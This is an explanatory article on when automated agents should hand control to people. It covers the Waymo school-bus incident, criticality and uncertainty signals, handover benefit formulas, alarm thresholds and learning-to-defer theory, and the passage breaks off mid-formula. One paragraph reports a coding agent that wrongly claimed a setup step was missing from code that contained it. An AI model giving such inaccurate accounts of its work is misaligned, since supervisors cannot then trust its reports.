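# When an AI agent should hand control to a human: criticality estimates, uncertainty signals and human response limits

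## What it means for an agent to hand control to a person

In robotics and artificial intelligence, a handover occurs when an automated agent passes control to a person. An agent is any system that chooses and carries out its own actions, such as a delivery robot, a driverless car or a program that edits software. Designers can build an agent to call a person when a measured signal suggests that the moment is important, risky or unfamiliar, and otherwise to act alone. This works only if the signal identifies moments when help is worth having, and the person takes over in time and does better than the agent would have.

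A case from Austin, Texas, shows how either part can go wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty driverless car run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, and Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then asked Waymo's remote assistance staff, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, though there was no crash.

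Once it had stopped, the car could wait, drive on, or refer the matter to a person. Strictly speaking, it only requested advice and kept control of the steering. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the company's driving system as able to use or reject what staff send back. But the worker's judgement was wrong and came before the car moved, so the case raises the same problem as a full handover.

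The record doesn't show whether the car would have done better alone. Waymo had recalled 3,067 cars a month earlier over a defect that, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), could make them pass school buses after first slowing or stopping. Waymo said it had finished the software fix in November 2025, but most of the incidents came later, and in November 2026 the US road safety regulator opened a query into whether the fix was adequate. Without the worker's "No", the car might have waited for the stop arms to fold, or it might have driven off anyway. Investigators can see only what happened after the handover, but its value also depends on what the car would have done without it.

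### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from numerical rewards, has a vocabulary for comparing such branches.

- A state, $s$, is a full description of the situation at one moment: where the car, the bus and the other traffic are, and whether the bus's lights are flashing.
- An action, $a$, is something the agent can do there, such as waiting or driving on.
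- A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the agent's rule for choosing: the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$.
- A reward, $R(s,a)$, is a number that scores the immediate result, perhaps slightly positive for progress and hugely negative for a collision.
- An action value, $Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots]$, is the total future reward expected if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows its policy afterwards. The discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, can make later rewards count for less.

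The value of a state, $V^{\pi}(s)$, is the average of its action values, weighted by the probability that the policy chooses each action. It is the expected return if the agent keeps following its policy.

A real agent has to estimate both the state and the values of its actions. A car infers the state from camera images and other sensor readings, and in Austin the car had to infer whether the signals were active. Its action values are usually learned from the same experience as its policy, so both can be wrong in the same situations. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car whose policy does not treat stopping at a red light as important. A trigger based on that car's own value estimates would not fire at red lights, where a passenger would most want it to.

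### Does it matter, is the agent unsure, would a person do better?

People often run three questions together when they talk about the right moment for a handover.

Criticality describes how much the choice of action matters. Huang and colleagues call a state critical when the action value varies greatly between actions, with a few good actions and many mediocre or bad ones. A car alone on a highway can speed up, slow down or drift to one side slightly with little effect on the outcome. If the vehicle in front slams on its brakes, the car has to brake too. One common estimate of criticality is the value gap, which is the best action's value minus the average or worst action's value.

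An agent's uncertainty reflects what it knows, so an agent can be unsure even when the choice doesn't matter. A delivery robot may be evenly split between passing a lamp post on the left and on the right, when either is fine. A robot can also have very little room for error in a situation it knows well. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point to familiar bottlenecks, such as moving an eating utensil close to somebody's mouth. They therefore pair a measure of novelty with a measure of risk, the estimated probability that the robot will fail its task from its current state.

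Risk comes closer to what a designer wants, but it doesn't account for whether a person would do better. A car sliding on ice towards a barrier has a high risk of failure, but a remote worker alerted half a second before impact can do nothing about it. Judging whether a person would do better requires some knowledge of that person. The hypothetical cases below show how much the answers to "Is the risk high?" and "Would a person do better?" can differ.

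| Situation | Does the choice matter? | Is the agent unsure? | Would a handover help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reliable car stops at an ordinary red light | Yes | No | No, the car already does the right thing |
| A robot picks a side of a lamp post | No | Yes | No, the request only costs time |
| A car slides on ice, half a second from a barrier | Perhaps | Yes | No, the person cannot act in time |
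| A car waits at a junction where a police officer is waving traffic through | Yes | Yes | Probably, if the person can see the officer |
| A car mistakes a stopped school bus for a parked one | Yes | No | Yes, but no uncertainty signal will prompt it |

The last row is the difficult case for any system that relies on the agent to request help, because the agent that most needs help does not detect that it needs it.

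### The benefit of a handover

The third question has a simple formula:

$$B(s) = V_H(s) - V_A(s) - c$$

$V_H(s)$ is the expected outcome if a person takes over in state $s$, $V_A(s)$ is the expected outcome if the agent continues, and $c$ is the value of the person's time in the same units. A handover is worth requesting when its net benefit, $B(s) = V_H(s) - V_A(s) - c$, is above zero.

Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discounting. Then $V_A$ is one minus the agent's risk, $V_H$ is one minus the person's, and the benefit is the agent's risk minus the person's risk minus the cost. If the agent would fail 10 times in 100, the person would fail 3 times in 100, and the cost of the person's attention equals 2 failures in 100, the benefit is 0.10 − 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.05, and the agent should call. If the person is tired or busy and would fail 9 times in 100,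 the benefit drops to −0.01 and the agent should not call, though nothing about the agent or the road has changed. A trigger that uses only the agent's risk would fire in both cases.

Several papers make much the same comparison. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) study an agent that decides at every time step whether to act or let an expert act, and that can also take control back. They score the agent by the task reward minus a penalty for the expert's help, which the user sets as a fraction of the average reward per action. At a fraction of 1, an agent that leaves the whole task to the expert scores roughly zero. For teams of people and robots, *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) gives a rule that compares the expected future costs of autonomous and human control, adds the costs of switching, and accounts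 for how likely the person is to step in unasked. A survey of the field, *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026), lists decision quality, delay and coordination cost as factors in transfer-of-control rules.

$V_H$ has to reflect the person who will actually answer, with the information and time that person will have. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for safe robots, points out that an emergency button protects little if the operator lacks information, training, physical access or time. It says a handover should convey the current state, the hazard, the task under way, the system's limits, the available actions and the time left to respond. The worker in Michigan got only a yes-or-no question. $V_H$ can also fall with every second of delay, because the state keeps changing while the person gets ready.

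$V_A$ depends on what else the agent could do. The coding agent in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) tried to open a script at the wrong path, although its earlier search had located the file, and later reported that a setup step was missing from code that contained it. A supervisor who noticed the failed read could take control, check the agent's later claims more carefully, or let it continue. Cars also have options besides handing over control and driving on. Several companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, for its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, that a car will typically pull over if it cannot reach its remote staff in time. The fair comparison for a handover is the best of these alternatives, because a designer who compares it only with blind continuation will overrate it.

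Hoque and colleagues express the burden on a supervisor as the number of switches to human control multiplied by the time each one takes, which is the delay of switching back and forth plus the length of the intervention. For example, eight interventions of 5 time steps each, with 10 steps lost to switching every time, take 8 × (10 + 5) = 120 steps, of which only 40 are useful work. When switching is slow, a few long interventions take less of the supervisor's time than many short ones.

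### Who starts the handover

In Austin, the car sent the request. Alternatively, a person can watch and step in at will, as a driving instructor does. Hoque and colleagues call methods "robot-gated" if the machine makes the request and "human-gated" if the person decides when to step in.

A person who watches the agent can catch the confident mistake in the last row of the table. But the person has to pay attention all the time, including the long stretches in which nothing goes wrong, and has to judge from outside when the robot needs help, which Hoque and colleagues consider unintuitive and unreliable. Watching also gets harder as the number of robots per person grows. Waymo said in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. These workers do not monitor the cars continuously, and they could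 not at that ratio.

Software agents present the same problem, with steps in place of vehicles. A user can approve every action of an agent that takes five, but this becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, as the AI company Anthropic observes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity, another AI company, have named this as a core vulnerability.

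Requests from the agent save human attention only if they are few and do not all come at once. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but, as the company explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they sometimes request a confirmation first. A spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Newsday that this looked more like a failure of operational management than of the cars' software. A commentary from Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to sort out if remote assistance treats each car as independent. In the formula, the value of $c$ for each request therefore rises with the number of other agents waiting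 for the same people.

### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

A trigger turns a signal into a request, usually by having the agent call a person when the signal exceeds a threshold. It can fail through a miss, when the agent needed to hand over control but did not call, or a false alarm, when it called unnecessarily. With the same signal, lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Hoque and colleagues let the supervisor state how often interruptions are acceptable, and set the thresholds from that. For a budget of 1 per cent, they set each threshold so that only the top 1 per cent of past readings exceed it. This controls the number of requests but does not ensure that they come at the right moments. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) also raises the objection that such criteria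 do not adjust as the agent becomes proficient.

By the formula, an agent needs help when the benefit of that help is positive. Researchers can seldom observe this benefit, so many tests count a request for help as correct if the agent went on to fail. The two standards differ because help can't prevent some failures, and some interventions spoil a run that was going well. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), on steering language-model agents, treats whether uncertainty identifies runs that fail and whether intervening improves them as separate questions.

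To judge a signal without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the signal scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect signal gets 1. The AUROC is only as meaningful as the definition of a positive case, and it doesn't reflect how rare such cases are. When they are rare, a signal that most people would call good can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 moments call for a handover, and a trigger catches 90 of them but also fires at a tenth of the rest. It would raise 990 false alarms, and only about one request in twelve would be worth the person's time.

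Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated agent puts its chance of success at 80 per cent, it succeeds about 80 per cent of the time. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every stated probability leaves it unchanged but makes a calibrated agent miscalibrated. An agent that always states its average success rate is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish one moment from another. If an agent can make only a fixed number of requests, ranking is enough to direct them to the most worrying moments. Deciding whether a particular request is worthwhile requires calibrated probabilities, because the formula subtracts one expected outcome from another.

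### Kinds of evidence

Theory can show which rule would be best if its assumptions about the agent and the person hold. Simulated tests can check a signal against known answers thousands of times, usually with a program standing in for the human. Replays come nearest to observing both branches. *ReplayRCA* (2026), for example, restores a language-model agent's environment to an earlier step and compares what follows a replacement action with what follows the original. This requires an environment that can be restored exactly, and the replacement need not come from a person under time pressure. Experiments with people and robots base $V_H$ on a real human's performance, mostly on short tasks. Laboratory studies of alarms can isolate how people respond to misses and false alarms, and driving experiments can measure how quickly people resume control and how well they then drive. Records of systems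 in use cover real operators and real stakes, but they show only the branch that was taken and often lack basic counts. All seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned declined to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

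## How criticality, uncertainty and risk are calculated

Many of the formulas that designers could use to trigger a handover come from research with another aim, which was to help agents learn faster with limited advice. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, had a trained agent watch a beginner learn the arcade game Pac-Man and suggest moves, but only a fixed number of times. To save its suggestions for tense moments, the teacher gave advice only where a state's importance passed a threshold:

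$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

The importance is zero if every move leads to the same score, and large if one move runs into a ghost and another leads to safety.

Torrey and Taylor credit this measure to Clouse's thesis *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996), which used it to approximate the learner's confidence. Clouse's learner asked for help when the gap between its own action values was small, because a small gap suggested that it could not tell which action was better. Torrey and Taylor instead calculated the gap from the teacher's fully learned values and gave advice when it was large.

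*Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) tested both large and small value gaps as triggers for requesting advice, again in Pac-Man. One learner asked for advice when the gap in its own values exceeded 50 points, and another when the gap fell below 30. Both learned faster than a learner without advice, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Learning was clearly best when the teacher stepped in only if the teacher's values marked the state as important and the learner was about to make a move the teacher would not have chosen. After 200 training games, this learner averaged 3,056 points, against 2,688 for the next best. Advising in all important states, whatever the learner's move, or correcting every mistake, whatever the state's importance, did no better than letting the learner ask. The experiment measured learning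 rather than handovers, but it suggests that a value gap is most useful alongside evidence that the agent is about to make a mistake.

### From importance to criticality

*The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2019) introduced "criticality" and expressed it as a number between 0 and 1. They describe it as proportional to the variance of the best policy's action values across the available actions. A person could supply the number, much as a driving instructor says "watch out" without saying whether to brake or steer. The agent then used the number to decide how far ahead to look when updating its value estimates.

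Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, derived a similar measure by asking how much the choice of action reduces the variance of the return. Write $G$ for the return and suppose that the agent picks its next action at random, with equal probabilities. The variance then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}[G \mid s] = \mathrm{Var}_a[Q(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_a\big[\mathrm{Var}[G \mid s,a]\big]$$

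The first part is the variation due to the choice of action, which Karino and colleagues use as their measure of importance. The second part is the variation that remains after the choice. If every action leads to the same coin toss, the outcome is very uncertain but the state isn't critical at all.

In the game Breakout, where a player moves a paddle to keep a ball from falling, Karino and colleagues' measure flagged moments when the agent had to move the paddle towards the ball. It did not flag a later moment when the paddle would hit the ball whatever the agent did. But they set their threshold so that a tenth of states count as critical, and such a threshold will flag a tenth of states even in a task where no choice matters much.

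Huang and colleagues gave two definitions, both based on the agent's own policy. The first uses action values, and calls a state critical when the best action is much better than a random one:

$$\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \bar Q^{\pi}(s) > t$$

Here $\bar Q^{\pi}(s)$ is the plain average of the action values in state $s$, and $t$ is a threshold. The second definition uses the entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions:

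$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s) < t$$

Low entropy means the policy strongly prefers a few actions. Huang and colleagues found the value-based definition more reliable in practice, because a policy can learn to raise its entropy by exploiting features of the environment, such as clipping of extreme commands.

### The versions of the value gap disagree

These formulas all give zero when every action is equally good, but they can rank other states differently. Suppose a car has 20 possible steering commands, each certain to lead to either success (100) or failure (0).

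| State | Best minus worst | Best minus mean | Standard deviation | Best minus second best |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Straight road: 19 commands are safe, 1 hits a wall | 100 | 5 | 21.8 | 0 |
| Narrow gap: 1 command is safe, 19 hit a wall | 100 | 95 | 21.8 | 100 |

The first and third measures can't distinguish an ordinary road from a narrow gap. The best-minus-mean formula can, but its score depends on which actions the designer lists. If the designer adds ten more commands that hit the wall, the straight road's score rises from 5 to about 37, although the road is the same and no sensible driver would use the new commands.

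In a longer paper, *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Spielberg and Azaria discuss a similar straight road. Most small changes of speed or direction there do no harm, so the variance may be low, even though a sudden turn could be disastrous. They suggest weighting each action by the probability that the agent will take it, which makes the road critical for a driver who is liable to swerve. Criticality then also depends on skill. For example, a chance at a three-point shot matters more for a professional basketball player than for a novice, who will probably miss anyway. The drawback for handovers is that an agent that always takes the same action in a given state has zero weighted variance there, even in the narrow gap and even if the action is wrong.

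Most of these measures also need good estimates for actions that a trained agent rarely takes. In *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tracked the variance of action values while agents learned to pass through a narrow gap between cliffs. Agents trained with one schedule for random exploration learned that the gap was critical but later lost this information, while agents trained with another kept it and earned similar rewards. In a highway simulator, measured criticality also fell in four dangerous scenarios while driving performance continued to improve. The researchers attribute the loss to how the agents explored, but the exact cause is unclear because the agents that lost the information in the cliff task had tried the fatal moves more often. Whatever the cause, an agent can perform well even when the differences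 between its action values no longer show which situations are dangerous.

Spielberg and Azaria raise a related objection to advice rules that rely on the agent's own model of its task. Early in training, when the agent most needs advice, that model is poor, so the agent is bad at choosing when to ask. In *Criticality-Based Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they had a person mark the critical areas in advance. In a small grid world, this beat importance-based advice narrowly with 200 pieces of advice and by a wider margin with 500. The person marked the cells along the short route to the goal, which is easy on a small map but much harder for a city or a large body of software.

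### Entropy, margins and disagreement

The simplest uncertainty signals are calculated from a single policy or set of action values. One is the policy's entropy, which for three actions ranges from 0 bits, when the policy always picks the same one, to 1.58 bits, when all three are equally likely. Another is the margin between the values of the best two actions, where a small margin counts as uncertainty. If an agent gives three actions values of 95, 94 and 0, the margin is only 1, but the gap between the best and worst is 95. An agent designed to call a person when the margin is small would do so here, even though by its own estimates it hardly matters which of the top two it picks, as long as it avoids the third.

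Neither signal directly shows whether the agent has experience of the situation. A neural network produces an output for any input, and it may score one action far above the others even in a scene unlike anything in its training data. One remedy is to train an ensemble, a set of networks that learn the same task separately, and measure how much their answers differ. The networks tend to learn the same answer where training data is plentiful, but their answers can diverge where there is too little data to constrain them.

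For a continuous action such as a steering angle, *CubeDAgger* (2025) gives the standard deviation of the $K$ proposed actions around their mean:

$$\sigma(s) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\bar a(s) - a_k(s)\big)^2}$$

If four networks propose angles of 9, 10, 10 and 11 degrees, the standard deviation is about 0.7 degrees. If they propose −20, 0, 20 and 40 degrees, it is about 22. The mean is 10 degrees in both cases, so a single averaged answer would hide the difference. Training many networks takes a lot of computation, so *DADAgger* (2023) runs one network several times with random parts switched off, a technique called dropout, and compares the outputs. It suggests measuring disagreement by entropy when the actions are separate options with no meaningful distance between them.

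Ensemble disagreement is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and could be reduced by more experience. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) calculates both for an agent that predicts a whole distribution of returns for each action instead of a single average. One of its epistemic measures is the average distance between the distributions that members of the ensemble predict. Its aleatoric measure is the variance within the worst part of the distribution for the action the agent is about to take. A handover may help more when the uncertainty is epistemic, because a person may recognise a scene that is new to the agent but has no special ability to predict chance events such as a tyre bursting.

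Out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data, can also work without comparing proposed actions. Amir and colleagues tested a learner that asked for advice when its current state was far from every state it had visited. It did about as well as the two learners that used value gaps. Other methods count how often an agent has visited each state, or estimate the count with a neural network when there are too many states to list.

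### Why ThriftyDAgger needs both novelty and risk

Treating unfamiliarity as a sign of danger depends on the assumption that experts rarely come close to failure. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) makes this assumption about the expert that a novice robot learns to imitate. States unlike those in the demonstrations are then more likely to be near a failure, so disagreement among the novice's networks, which the paper calls "doubt", can be used as a proxy for danger.

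The assumption is reasonable for a robot that can stay well away from a wall, but it fails when the task requires the expert to go near danger. Every demonstration of placing a cup on a crowded shelf ends a few centimetres from the other cups, so the networks have plenty of data there and may agree closely, even though a small error would knock something over. Novelty therefore misses the familiar bottlenecks that Hoque and colleagues point to, because it doesn't measure how precisely the robot has to act.

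An alternative is to let the novice act if its action is close enough to the expert's. A fixed limit on the difference works poorly because the same difference matters more in some states than in others. Suppose a robot and a person would move a gripper to points 2 cm apart. The difference is harmless in open air but could ruin an attempt to grasp a cable. A 1 cm limit would hand control to the person in both cases, and a 3 cm limit would do so in neither. Menda and colleagues also object that a single limit is too strict far from danger and too loose near it. They add a second limit, on the novice's doubt, and let the novice act only if it meets both. Their rule still requires the expert's action. An expert can supply it during training, but having to ask for it in use would remove much of the benefit of a handover request.

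ThriftyDAgger, the method that Hoque and colleagues developed, measures novelty and risk separately. For novelty, it trains an ensemble on random samples of the supervisor's demonstrations. A robot arm's action is a list of numbers, one for each direction of movement, so the method calculates the variance of each number across the ensemble and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{Novelty}(s) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\mathrm{Var}_k\big[a_{k,j}(s)\big]$$

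Here $d$ is the number of components in an action, and $a_{k,j}$ is component $j$ of the action that network $k$ proposes. For risk, the method learns an action value whose only reward is reaching the goal:

$$\mathrm{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat Q_{\mathcal{G}}(s,a)$$

$\hat Q_{\mathcal{G}}$ estimates the discounted probability that the robot will reach the set of successful states $\mathcal{G}$ if it takes action $a$ and then follows its own policy. Unlike the value gap, risk uses only the value of the action the robot intends to take. Risk can therefore be high at a familiar bottleneck, where novelty is low. Hoque and colleagues trust the risk estimate only near states they trained it on, so the robot requests help in an unfamiliar state whatever the estimated risk.

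Because of the discount, risk isn't exactly the probability of failure. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a robot that is certain to succeed in 50 steps has a $\hat Q_{\mathcal{G}}$ of $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61, so its "risk" is 0.39. One step from the goal, its risk would be 0.01. A long but safe task can look riskier than a short and slightly dangerous one. Hoque and colleagues note that their estimate only has to separate risky states from others. That is enough for a threshold set by rank, but not for the benefit formula.

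### Two opposite readings of entropy

Huang and colleagues flag a state as critical when the policy's entropy is low, whereas an agent with an uncertainty trigger calls a person when entropy is high. An agent that used both rules with the same threshold would call a person in almost every state.

What a policy's entropy indicates depends on how the agent learned the policy. Huang and colleagues used maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly. The agent has a reason to vary its actions where the choice makes little difference and to act consistently where it matters, so high entropy suggests indifference. They warn that ordinary reinforcement learning may produce a policy that is nearly deterministic everywhere, in which case every state would be critical by the entropy definition.

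For an agent that learns from human examples, high entropy can mean that there were too few examples or that people solved the problem in different ways. If half the demonstrators steer left around a lamp post and half steer right, a well-fitted policy will be evenly split between the two, although both are safe. Ensembles have a similar weakness. Menda and colleagues assume that the expert mostly favours one action in each state. If that assumption is false, networks that have learned to pass the lamp post on different sides will show high variance, and their average action will be to steer straight at it.

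The two rules also had different purposes. Huang and colleagues wanted to help people judge when to take control of a robot by showing them how it behaves in the states it treats as critical. Seeing that a car strongly prefers to brake at a red light helps a passenger judge the car, but that preference is no reason for the car to call a human.

### Five states in which the signals pick different moments

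An invented example illustrates these differences with numbers. An agent has three possible actions in each of five states and takes the one with the highest estimated chance of success. The table's values are percentages or percentage points, except entropy, which is in bits. Entropy is calculated on the assumption that the agent's policy gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q/10}$, where $Q$ is the action's estimated chance of success in per cent. Estimated risk is 100 minus the best estimate, and the benefit is calculated without subtracting anything for the person's time.

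| State | Agent's estimates | Best minus mean | Entropy | Estimated risk | True success if agent continues | Success if person takes over | Benefit |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 98, 20, 10 | 55.3 | 0.01 | 2 | 98 | 97 | −1 |
| B | 95, 95, 94 | 0.3 | 1.58 | 5 | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| C | 96, 95, 95 | 0.7 | 1.58 | 4 | 40 | 85 | 45 |
| D | 97, 30, 20 | 48 | 0.02 | 3 | 15 | 80 | 65 |
| E | 12, 10, 8 | 2 | 1.57 | 88 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

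The value gap ranks A first because the choice there matters a great deal, but the agent already chooses correctly, and a handover would slightly reduce the chance of success. D, where help is worth the most, ranks second. C ranks near the bottom because the agent wrongly believes that all three actions are safe.

A trigger that fires at high entropy would call for help in B, C and E. It can't distinguish B, where help adds nothing, from C, where it adds 45 points. It would also miss D, where the agent strongly prefers an action that usually fails. Huang and colleagues' low-entropy definition picks out A and D, so it has the same problem as the value gap.

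Any risk threshold between 5 and 88 per cent flags only E. The agent correctly predicts that it will probably fail there, but the person would fail just as often. The agent estimates its risk at 4 per cent in C, where the true risk is 60 per cent, and at 3 per cent in D, where the true risk is 85 per cent.

Suppose the agent could make only two requests across the five states. Choosing the two states with the highest value gaps, A and D, would give a combined benefit of 64 points. Choosing the two with the highest entropy, B and C, would give 45 points, and choosing the two with the highest risk, E and B, would give zero. Two states chosen at random would give about 44 points on average, and the best pair, C and D, would give 110. These totals depend on invented numbers and do not show which signal works best in practice.

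A different formula for combining the three estimates would not solve the problem. The estimates in B and C are almost identical, yet the benefits are 0 and 45. Those in A and D are also similar, with benefits of −1 and 65. Telling these cases apart requires other information, about the agent's errors and the person's ability. Ensemble disagreement could supply some of it if C and D were unfamiliar to the agent, since separately trained networks might then propose different actions. But if every network had learned the same mistake from the same data, they would agree on the wrong action, and novelty would be low as well.

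## Theory: when a single decision should go to an expert

A handover is easiest to analyse when each decision has no effect on later ones. For example, a program reads a chest X-ray and either gives an answer or passes the image to a radiologist, and neither choice affects the next patient. Most of the theory concerns classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Researchers have worked out exactly the best rule for when a classifier should hand a decision to an expert.

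### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs $c_e$, asking an expert costs $c_r$, and a right answer costs nothing. If the classifier's best answer is right with probability $p$, answering has an expected cost of $(1-p)c_e$. Asking is cheaper when $(1-p)c_e > c_r$, or

$$p < 1 - \frac{c_r}{c_e}$$

Chow's rule comes from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Under this rule, if asking an expert is a fifth as bad as making a mistake, the classifier should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 0.8.

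The estimate of $p$ doesn't have to be exact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, the decision is the same whether $p$ is 0.88 or 0.96. With two classes, the better answer has at least an even chance of being right, so a classifier should never defer to the expert if the penalty for deferring is more than half the penalty for a mistake.

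Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the share of rejected cases changes with the threshold. When the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.81, for example, each newly rejected case has roughly a 0.2 chance of error. A designer can therefore add up the expected errors without knowing the right answers.

All this assumes the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, a classifier overconfident about one disease could have a stricter threshold for that disease alone.

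Chow's rule follows from the formula for the benefit of a handover when the expert is always right. The rule changes little if the expert makes mistakes at the same rate on every kind of case. If that rate is 5 per cent, the threshold drops from 0.80 to 0.75.

### Adding the expert's own accuracy

Real experts are better at some cases than others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed "learning to defer", in which a system takes account of the expert's strengths and weaknesses as well as its own. They proved that the older approach is the special case in which the expert's expected loss is the same for every case. Their example is a classifier that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the classifier would send these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the classifier should answer despite its low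 confidence. For illnesses the doctor knows well, the classifier should refer more cases than it would based on its own confidence alone.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, wrote the loss of the combined system as

$$L(h,r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=0] + \mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=1]\big]$$

Here $x$ is the information the classifier has, $y$ is the right answer, $h(x)$ is the classifier's answer and $m$ is the expert's. The deferral rule $r(x)$ is 1 if the case goes to the expert and 0 if it doesn't. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the loss is the share of cases in which whoever decides is wrong. The best possible system picks the most probable class when it answers, and defers when

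$$P(m=y\mid x) \;\ge\; \max_k P(y=k\mid x)$$

In words, it defers when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best answer. As in the benefit formula, any cost of asking counts against the expert. If the expert also knows things that the classifier doesn't, such as the patient's history, the probability on the left is the expert's success rate over all the cases that look like $x$ to the classifier.

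Two equally common kinds of case show how much the expert's accuracy can matter. Asking is free in this example.

| | Classifier's accuracy | Expert's accuracy | With a confidence threshold of 0.8 | With the optimal rule |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Case A | 0.70 | 0.60 | Expert decides: 0.60 | Classifier decides: 0.70 |
| Case B | 0.90 | 0.99 | Classifier decides: 0.90 | Expert decides: 0.99 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.795 | 0.75 | 0.845 |

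The confidence threshold gets both decisions wrong and does worse than the classifier or the expert alone. No other threshold would fix this, since one below 0.70 leaves every decision to the classifier and scores 0.80, while one above 0.90 sends every decision to the expert and scores 0.795. Better calibration wouldn't help either, because the classifier's confidence already matches its accuracy exactly. The threshold rule also needs the expert's accuracy in each case, which the classifier's confidence doesn't provide.

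The optimal rule is optimal only for the loss it minimises, and the combined system can be less fair than either the classifier or the human alone. Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on tweets, with a simulated moderator who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. They compared how often harmless tweets in each group were wrongly flagged. The gap between the groups was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the moderator, but 0.449 for a system that deferred to whichever of them had the higher estimated confidence.

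### Why designers train on a substitute loss

A designer doesn't know the probabilities in the optimal rule and has, at best, records of past cases, each with the input, the right answer and the expert's answer. It is hard to train a neural network by directly minimizing the number of mistakes the system makes on these records. Training adjusts the network's parameters in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss, but a tiny change in the parameters usually changes no answers. The number of mistakes then stays the same, so it can't be used to choose the direction of the next step.

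Methods that don't rely on nudges face a different, computational obstacle. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) studies linear systems, which separate cases with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. The paper proves that even when some linear classifier and linear deferral rule together make no mistakes, no efficient algorithm can be sure of finding a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss. The proof assumes that the complexity classes NP and RP differ, as most computer scientists believe. Without deferral, a perfect linear classifier is easy to find if one exists. The paper also gives an exact method, but it is practical only for moderately sized problems.

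Designers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the number of mistakes. A surrogate is consistent if the true loss approaches its minimum whenever the surrogate does. This guarantee assumes that the search covers every possible function and uses the true probabilities rather than a finite set of records.

Mozannar and Sontag gave the first consistent surrogate for deferral with more than two classes. It treats "ask the expert" as one more class. The network produces a score for each ordinary class and one for deferral, written $\perp$, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into positive shares $q$ that add up to 1. The loss on one record is

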